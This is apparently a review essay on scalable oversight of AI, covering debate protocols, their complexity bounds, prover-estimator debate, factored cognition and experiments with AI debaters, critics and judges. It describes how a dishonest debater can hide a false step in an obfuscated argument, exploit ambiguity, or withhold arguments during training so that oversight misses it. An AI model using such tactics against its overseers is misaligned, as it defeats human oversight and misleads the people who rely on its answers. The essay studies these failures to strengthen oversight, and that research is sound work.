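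To see how small this number can be, picture a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. In a circuit with *s* gates, that number is log₂ *s* bits long. The judge reads it, then reads the gate's output and its two inputs, which makes

log₂ *s* + 3

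bits in all. The same trick works on a debate that already has a polynomial-time judge. The claimant writes out the judge's own calculations, and the opponent points to a mistake in them. In this way, the judge needs only on the order of log *n* bits for every problem in PSPACE. The paper also proves the converse. Any problem that a judge can decide with so few bits lies in PSPACE, provided that the judge may use a fixed set of hints for each input length.

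No judge can do much better. Each bit can determine where the judge looks next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ places to look. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, 2^ℓ must be at least *n*. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits when the input is a million bits long, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for such an input, and the upper limit depends on the size of the circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the formula gives 43. That is still very little to read, but somebody has to produce the trillion outputs, which is possible in the theorem because the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether the judge can read so little when the debaters have limited power or when the question depends on human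 values. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since checking one gate takes a moment but deciding whether one clause of a contract is fair may take a lawyer an afternoon.

### Proofs from a single AI

All of these results need an honest debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate works only if the two AIs have equal abilities and the right incentives, and at least one is truthful. Their protocols use a single AI, which may be dishonest, but their main results apply only to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong.

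Suppose an AI combines 10,000 human judgements, and the result would stay the same even if 1,000 of them were wrong, so ε = 0.1. If the AI reports a false result, more than 1,000 of the judgements it used must be wrong. A judge who checks 50 of them at random will miss every wrong one with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. The AI also has to prove that the judgements lead to the reported result, which ordinary interactive proofs can handle because that part involves no oracle. It must not change the judgements once it knows which ones the judge will check. In one version, the AI first sends a short code computed from all the judgements, and it would have to break the cryptography to find different ones that fit the code.

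No single-AI protocol of this kind can cover every task. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which uses tasks whose result depends on every answer, so the judge has to check them all. The paper's opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, is close to such a task. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces random mistakes but does not make the contract robust. If five people judge each of 400 passages, three wrong answers out of 2,000 can still change the verdict when they concern the same passage. For such a contract, an opponent that reads every passage is much more useful than a random sample.

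Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that are not robust. It needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree, a kind of formula for which two different examples rarely agree at a random point. A database can be converted to this form, but there is no comparable way to convert human judgement.

A follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026), replaces the cryptography with a developer's ability to return an AI to an earlier state. The judge saves the AI's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks another. The AI cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions because it does not remember them, unless it has stored notes outside the saved state.

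They tested this on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that sees six pixels of an image and guesses the digit, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses. The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 guesses, regardless of how many were in the vote. In the largest runs, the judge took about an eighth as long as a direct calculation, and the AI's side took about 60 times as long. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority vote, the judge could have estimated the result from about as many random guesses without an AI. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol runs and how long it takes, but the protocol gave the judge no advantage over simple sampling. It should be more useful for computations that process the oracle's answers further, but the experiment did not include any.

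### When the opponent does not know which part is wrong

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reintroduces the second AI but requires less of it. The claimant splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent has to understand how the conclusion depends on them but doesn't have to know which are false.

Suppose the claimant says that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. If fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims are false, and an opponent that picks one at random has about a one in four chance of hitting a false one. If the claimant had said 50 of 99, one false subclaim would be enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol therefore lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the claimant loses if the objection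 is correct. This rule also rejects some true claims, since a truthful claimant whose evidence really is 50 to 49 has to find another argument or lose.

The paper measures this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, such that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With the 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If the errors change the conclusion, an opponent that picks subclaims in proportion to their weights hits a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

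The claimant then splits the chosen subclaim in the same way, and this continues for *d* levels until a person can judge what is left. In each run, a false claim fails with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 300 runs would catch a false claim 99 times in 100. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million.

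These guarantees hold for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol for the same tasks, guarantees correct answers only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy in the new protocol, meaning it is each AI's best choice whatever the other does. The paper argues that developers can train AIs towards such a strategy more reliably than towards one that depends on the opponent.

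The paper also proves that its protocol is close to the best possible. If people's judgement is a black box, any method needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find the flaw, counting both the opponent's and the judge's. In the sum of 1,024 numbers, a total is right only if both subtotals are right, so ρ = 2, and ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An opponent that knows only the structure of the argument has to check as much as someone who reads the whole list. The judge in the debate had to check only ten additions because the opponent had already done the rest of the work.

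### Which assumptions are easier to secure

Each result depends on conditions that a developer would have to meet in practice.

| Result | The judge | The task | The AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate reaches PSPACE (2018) | Is right about the question at the end of the debate | Leads to such a question within a polynomial number of rounds | Play optimally, with unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Can rate the disputed step | Has a written solution in steps that people can check | One is truthful, can do the whole task and predicts human judgements accurately |
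| Debate Query Complexity (2026) | Is right about one elementary step | Has an exact description | Play optimally, with unlimited computing power |
| Single-AI proofs (2026) | Is right about a small sample of answers | Has an exact description, and is robust or uses a low-degree oracle | The AI may lie, but in some versions it must be unable to break cryptography |
| Instance-optimal protocol (2026) | Is right about the last subclaim | Splits into subclaims with low sensitivity, over few levels | A truthful claimant can answer every subclaim, and the opponent can calculate the sensitivity |

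A judge who is right about small questions is usually the easiest of these to secure. A developer can test people on single additions or single studies with known answers. Asking several people can reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as a major unsolved problem for debate.

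Tasks vary more in whether they split into checkable steps. For sums and circuits, the task's definition provides the steps. For a research project, an AI has to propose the split, and the judge has to confirm that the subclaims, if correct, would establish the conclusion. If forty of the 66 papers reuse one dataset, the majority vote counts the same evidence forty times, and a judge may need an expert's knowledge to notice. UK AISI also expects most practical tasks to include at least one unstable step. An AI that misunderstands the question can get every later step right and still give a useless answer. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the judge cannot describe the computation. The clinic manager is in this position if she does not know what a correct booking program has to do.

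The proofs show that honesty wins under good play, but not that training will produce good play. A developer can partly check whether it does by giving debaters false claims and recording how often the debaters expose them. UK AISI warns that a debater might withhold its best arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and these tests could miss that failure. UK AISI also considers the debate protocols up to prover-estimator debate insufficient in at least some way.

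Finding the error is the hardest condition to meet, because it can take as much work as the original task. This is not a problem when machines can easily do that work and only the judge's time is scarce, as with the 1,024 numbers. The condition is also weaker than requiring an assistant already known to be safe, because the judge does not need to know in advance which AI is honest. But if neither AI can find the error, honesty alone does not help the judge. The opponent then has to rely on arguments with low sensitivity, and the lower bound shows that no better set of rules will make other arguments work as long as human judgement remains a black box.

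## Decomposition when nobody can find the flaw

Unlike a sum, most questions that people want to put to an AI have no obvious division into smaller ones. Somebody has to invent the split, and other people or models have to answer the pieces without seeing the whole. Researchers call this factored cognition. Ought, a research organisation that ran several of the early experiments, gives an example on its *Factored Cognition* project page. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but may hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. The copies also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that their answers come back at once. If each copy may call on 100 more, the question gets 10,101 quarter-hours of thought, which is more than a year of full-time work, although nobody has thought about it for longer than 15 minutes.

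Iterated amplification replaces the copies with a model. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that each new model learns to imitate a person working with the previous one, so it stands in for a deeper tree of questions.

### Early experiments with people

Each subtask has to be self-contained, so that someone can solve it without knowing what it is for, and this proved hard to arrange. *Solving math problems by relay* reports an experiment from late 2018 in which people took turns writing programs. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and notes to someone new to the problem. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes to read what others had tried. The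 same player did best when an earlier player had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug usually required understanding both the problem and the code. The experimenters could not tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

Ought (2020) used decomposition to check claims rather than produce answers. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step did.

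Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought saw the data before choosing the pass mark that gave these figures, and judges disagreed so much that other pass marks gave very different results. Under a less favourable rule, the procedure accepted 9 of the false claims and rejected 12 of the true ones, so 21 of its 49 verdicts were wrong, compared with about 24 expected from tossing a coin. It also took some 30 judgements per claim to assess a review that one person could read in a few minutes. Ought hoped to apply the method to much longer texts, where it might save time, but this experiment did not establish a gain.

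In 8 of the 9 cases where judges accepted a false claim, they failed to notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics caused the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so had no way to point out the gap. The double-booking fault is similar because it lies between two steps that each look correct.

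### How small errors add up

Ought's larger arguments had about four steps each. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion needs all of them. If the steps are independent and each is 99.9% likely to be true, the argument is sound with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each step would have to be 99.995% likely to be true, and people can seldom judge anything that precisely.

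Spot checks do not help much either. If exactly one of the 1,000 steps is bad, a judge who checks 50 at random finds it 5% of the time and would have to check 950 to find it 95% of the time. Random checks worked in the single-AI proofs only because it took many errors to change the result, whereas here it takes only one.

Debate is supposed to avoid this problem by giving the judge an opponent who points directly to the flawed step. Barnes's experiments tested whether a real opponent could do that.

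### The flaws that Barnes fixed

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI used human experts as stand-ins for advanced AI. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares the oversight problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and wrong answers. The team took short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

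The team chose this high target because a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown that honesty had a clear advantage. The first debates fell short, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. In free-text exchanges, the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team responded with a fixed structure. Each side stated a few short claims and objected to the other side's, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

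This made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest side. A debater might argue that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. When the opponent attacked the displacement claim, the debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone, which does sink and displace more water. When the opponent attacked the spilling claim, the debater used it to mean the ice and the air together. The team introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team imitated this by returning to the earlier point whenever an answer was surprising.

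*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists further repairs. If every claim was true but the overall impression was misleading, the honest debater could make that impression the subject of the next round. To discourage debaters from prolonging the debate by asking the same thing repeatedly, the rules now deducted a little from a debater's score each time that debater chose a topic. Irving, who had hired Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that the team quickly found and fixed one flaw after another until it reached one it could not fix.

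Barnes had encountered an early case while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she could not find the flaw.

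### Arguments with one hidden error

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one half of this argument is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which.

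A dishonest debater can do something similar without any special mathematics. Suppose she has to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false as far as either debater can tell, and makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is false, the first is false, and if *A* is true, the second is false because *F* is false. Nobody knows which case holds. She can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, exactly one of them false. Halving exposed the wrong total in the list of 1,024 numbers, but here it helps her hide the lie, because the opponent can only guess which half to attack.

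The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these subclaims, she is either defending something true or has collected so many false ones that her wrong answer follows easily from them. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

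The honest debater can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. In both cases, the judge hears one side call a complicated argument sound and the other call it flawed, and almost any step she checks is correct. She cannot reject all long arguments, because honest experts need them too. An experienced physicist may reach an answer quickly with concepts that a layperson lacks, but has to spell everything out to justify it to a layperson, and the result can be long and easy to overturn. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments, they found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small point for the honest side to win it.

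They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are. Cross-examination had raised the hope that debate could settle questions in NEXP, a complexity class whose proofs may be exponentially long. With debaters of limited computing power, debate could be expected to settle only questions in MA, where one side can write out the whole proof and the judge can check it using random choices.

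Decomposition without debate has the same weakness. In a reply to a reader, Barnes explained that the equivalent problem in iterated amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer. The resulting tree of questions can give a wrong answer, and nobody can tell it from a good tree without unpacking all of it.

The evidence for the problem consists of a proof-like construction and a set of arguments about physics. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in those arguments, Barnes said the team had not tested this systematically. So nobody has measured how often the tactic would work, or for what share of questions. In the experiments, though, people found the tactic on their own while trying to win, so it is plausible that training could lead AI debaters to it too.

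### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) still splits up the argument but gives the opponent an easier job than finding the error. Doubly-efficient debate had avoided the problem by making the claimant write out the whole argument, which can be impractically long. The new protocol has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob.

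1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely each answer is to be correct.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 until a person can judge what is left.

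Alice receives a small opening reward that is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer. Each later round compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. Alice gains the difference multiplied by a stake if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses that amount if it is in the other direction. If she said "about right", neither player gains or loses anything. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise steeply, and for one reasonable choice of settings each round counts 80 times as much as the one before.

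Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, each subclaim into ten parts, and each part into ten small steps, which makes 1,000 steps. One step is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that her claim is false but gives each of the ten subclaims about a 90% chance of being true. These figures are consistent if he makes them depend on one another. With only two subclaims, he could give the first a 50% chance and say that the second is certainly false if the first is true. Alice then picks one of the ten subclaims, and Bob gives each of its parts a 99% chance. At the last level, he gives each step 99.9%. Barnes and Christiano had already used dependent probabilities in their rules.

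If Alice says that 99.9% is too low, she is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 of the final stake each time. The other time, she has picked the false step and loses 0.999 of the stake, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has defeated the argument by being honest about his uncertainty, even though he could not find the flaw.

If Alice tells the truth, Bob still has an incentive to call her claim false, because doing so denies her the opening reward. He then has to defend low probabilities for true subclaims. Either he gives way in a later round or the person contradicts him in the last round. Because the stakes rise, Alice then gains more than she had lost.

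### What stability rules out

This defence of the honest prover needs an assumption called stability. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but Bob gives the same figures as before. Alice gains 0.001 in every debate, compared with an average of zero when she lied. It would take around 1,000 debates to see the difference, about as many as it takes to check every step. If she needs more subclaims in each split, the gain shrinks, and once it falls below the opening payment, Bob does better by lying.

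Formally, an argument is stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so with ε = 0.1, errors of up to ten percentage points in the subclaims may shift the conclusion by at most five. A majority vote among three independent pieces of evidence meets this condition. If each is 90% likely to be right, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so the conclusion shifts by 2.8 points. A chain of ten steps that must all be true is not stable, because if each step is 90% likely to be true, the whole chain is only 35% likely to be.

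Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without a stable argument, an honest prover may fail to earn her reward for a true answer, but a dishonest prover still gains nothing on average from a false one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues qualify this claim in the technical paper. They show that an unstable argument can become stable if each human judgement in it has enough independent evidence, because a majority vote can then replace the single judgement. But if developers rely on this, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. If three pieces of evidence all come from one source that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, not the 2.8% expected if they were independent.

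The guarantee against lies also holds only on average over many questions, so a particular false answer may still do well. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. It builds the strategy by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, but each step uses the correct answers, which nobody has. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains a factor of 2^(2*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about a trillion for twenty.

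Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the model gives both the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one AI, and that the result would not hold if Alice were much stronger. Another reader asked about people who consistently underrate claims that sound negative. Irving agreed that such a bias could break the method before the rules of the debate mattered.

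### Barnes's objection and the reply

In a response to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on the AI Alignment Forum, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition-based methods. She also found the paper's title a little misleading. She wrote that the protocol does not solve her original examples, because the problem was to tell long honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She considered the definition of stability very strict because it excludes any proof that needs all of its steps to be correct.

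Irving agreed with Barnes and said he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, suggested that the result should matter more to anyone who had thought obfuscation would let false arguments win. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of getting true arguments accepted. On that reading, they disagree about very little. The protocol addresses the danger that liars will win, but how many true answers it can accept remains open.

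That is partly an empirical question. Barnes acknowledged that obfuscation might be rare in practice, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the book's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence of a proof's naturalness would look like. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that any method of scalable oversight might run into them once AI is beyond reliable human supervision.

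### A test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper from an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play Alice and Bob. The questions were multiple-choice and about passages that were often several thousand words long. Two copies of a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator, and stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims in place of people.

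Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly to match the stronger models' verdicts, which should have been easier than learning from the debate alone. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with rewards for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for splits that led to correct answers. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters gave similarly erratic results.

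In one debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each of them a probability near 50% even though it had access to the passage. The final verdicts were also noisy. Guan and Hou argue that these failures worsen one another, because incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, unreliable verdicts make it harder for the estimator to learn, and a poor estimator gives the prover little to learn from.

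Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not merely a matter of scale, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A model that cannot split a question sensibly would fail under any system of rewards, and much more capable models were available by 2026. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. They say the results do not refute the theory. The experiment does show that rewards that are good in theory are not enough to produce good play. Guan and Hou recommend making the final verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator separately, and testing for hidden flaws only once training works.

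### From false acceptance to false rejection

If training worked perfectly, the benefit would depend on how many true answers have stable arguments. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are false, every answer has a 1,000-step argument, and each false answer's argument has its flaw in a single step. A judge who checks 50 random steps accepts 19 of the 20 false answers on average. If she never rejects a sound step, she accepts all 80 true answers, so she gives 19 wrong verdicts. If we treat the payoffs of prover-estimator debate as verdicts, suppose that it rejects all 20 false answers but also every true answer without a stable argument. It then gives 8 wrong verdicts if 90% of the true answers have a stable argument, and 40 if only half do. It matches the judge's 19 when about 76% have one.

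Nobody knows the percentage, and it surely varies between kinds of work. A conclusion that rests on many separate studies may qualify easily, but a security proof that fails if any line is wrong does not. Developers who most fear accepting bad answers may prefer the protocol even at 50%. But a judge could also avoid accepting bad answers by rejecting every answer, with no protocol at all, so the protocol is worth using only if it lets enough good answers through.

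It removes one difficulty outright, since Bob no longer has to find a flaw that may be impossible to find. Alice must still build arguments that survive small errors, and the developer must train Bob to give well-judged probabilities. Both are tasks for machines, and better models may make them easier. Judging whether evidence is independent is more troublesome because it can fall to the person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that when Alice writes software, she should supply enough reliable tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any single test. But the clinic manager's 300 passing tests all share one blind spot, and she doesn't know enough about programming to notice it.

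## What debaters and critics add to a judge's accuracy

An AI can also help a judge without dividing an argument into subclaims. It can point to the lines of a booking program that let two patients book the same slot, or argue against another AI that says the program is correct. Researchers have tested both kinds of help with people and weaker models as judges. In the simplest experiments, they prompt already trained models to argue or criticise, and do not train them on the judge's verdicts. These experiments leave out the risk that an AI learns to exploit a particular judge, but they can show whether the help improves verdicts.

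### Hidden texts and visible answers

Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer exam questions and questions about long stories with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. They did much better than people without the chatbot, and also better than the chatbot alone, so they evidently learned from it while catching some of its errors.

Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more useful critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that model critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the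 reviewers seem to have contributed mainly by rejecting false reports.

Debate started less well, with the negative result that Parrish and colleagues reported in *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Michael and colleagues had more success when they hid the story the questions were about from the judge and used experienced debaters. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, they hired half of New York University's debate team, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

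Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AIs in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for AI judges, none of whom had read the story. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants improved. However, the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* warned that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Consultancy would look better with a less gullible judge.

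Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2024 when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. On tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably beat a judge working alone. Some of the gain therefore came from access to the text rather than better judgement, because a debater can settle a dispute by quoting the decisive sentence from a text the judge can't see. The clinic manager already has all 12,000 lines of her program, so the weaker results are more relevant to her.

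### A critic that checks better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. One AI, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic says whether it agrees and why, both argue for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The critic is free to agree, so neither side has to defend something it considers false. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

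They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from looking good by giving the same verdict every time. Take the verdict "correct". Precision is the share of solutions the judge called correct that really were, and recall is the share of truly correct solutions that the judge called correct. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all of them is right 80% of the time, but her F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so her macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge who accepts 72 of the correct solutions and 8 of the incorrect ones is right 84% of the time, and her macro-F1 is 0.75. Macro-F1 can rise much more than accuracy when a judge catches more incorrect solutions, so a gain of 14 points in macro-F1 does not mean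 14 fewer wrong verdicts in 100.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
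| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points, within chance | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points, within chance | 67% and 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges in the table but had no measurable effect on the last two. Elasky and colleagues explain that for debate to help, the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. The last two judges had critics that were no better than they were at classifying solutions. These judges also checked less after seeing a critic's statements, and tended to summarise them instead of working through an example.

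The rule of thumb that checking is easier than producing, which people use to justify oversight, held in all five cases but did not predict where oversight would improve. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them. Debaters that solved 60 to 74% of the problems classified 76 to 91% of solutions correctly, yet debate failed for two of the five judges. A weaker judge is also better at checking than at producing, and it gains from a critic only if the critic is better at checking than the judge is.

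Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions less often than with consultancy, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often. This reduces wrong verdicts whatever the mix of good and bad solutions. Unlike the critics that McAleese and colleagues tested, these critics seldom invented objections. They erred mostly by approving wrong solutions.

Opus 4.5's results as a judge show why both false acceptances and false rejections still have to be counted. When it saw only the solutions, it rejected many correct ones. Seeing one critique made it accept 33.3 percentage points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the incorrect ones. The critique therefore reduces wrong verdicts unless more than about 80% of solutions are wrong. If a false acceptance does five times as much harm as a false rejection, the critique reduces total harm only when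 fewer than about 44% are wrong. Opus 4.6 got about 40% of these puzzles wrong, so the critique would still have helped, but only slightly.

### The price of the improvement

Nearly all of the debate's effect on the judge's verdicts came from the critic's first message. When the judge saw only the solution and that message, its verdicts matched those after a full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a developer who only needs a verdict can skip them. They may matter more in training, which the experiment did not include.

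Extra computing time does not explain the gain either, at least on code. Elasky and colleagues ran a version with two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, which gave the judge more to read but no independent check. This had no clear effect on the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638.

A developer could also spend the money on a better judge. When judging from the solution alone, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.661 and the larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.801. With a critique from the larger model, the smaller judge scored 0.846. The larger model was therefore somewhat more useful as a critic than as the only judge, though using it as a critic adds the cost of a call to the smaller model. Showing a genuine gain requires comparing methods at the same cost, and this comparison comes close, but the margins of error overlap slightly. When the larger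 model was both critic and judge, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Part of the gain from debate also came from instructions that hurt the judge's performance in consultancy, the baseline. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to demand a concrete failing example. When the researchers removed these warnings, the smaller Qwen judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain fell by half, to 7.3 points.

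With a critic, the three successful judges all ended within three points of the critic's own score. None did noticeably better than the critic, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants did better than their chatbot. If the critic were known to be honest, a developer could use its verdicts directly. The judge is there in case the critic is dishonest, and these critics had no reason to mislead anyone. So the experiment shows that a judge can use good advice, but not that it would resist misleading advice from an equally skilled critic.

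In each of the five pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, either both conditions held or neither did, so the data don't show what would happen if a good critic advised a careless judge or a poor critic a careful one. The samples were also too small to rule out gains of up to 3 to 5 points for the two judges that did not respond.

### People who start with a false belief

Human judges bring opinions with them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who thinks no supersonic passenger aircraft ever flew is more likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. The researchers chose participants so that about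 half held the correct general belief and half the false one.

In the debate group, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

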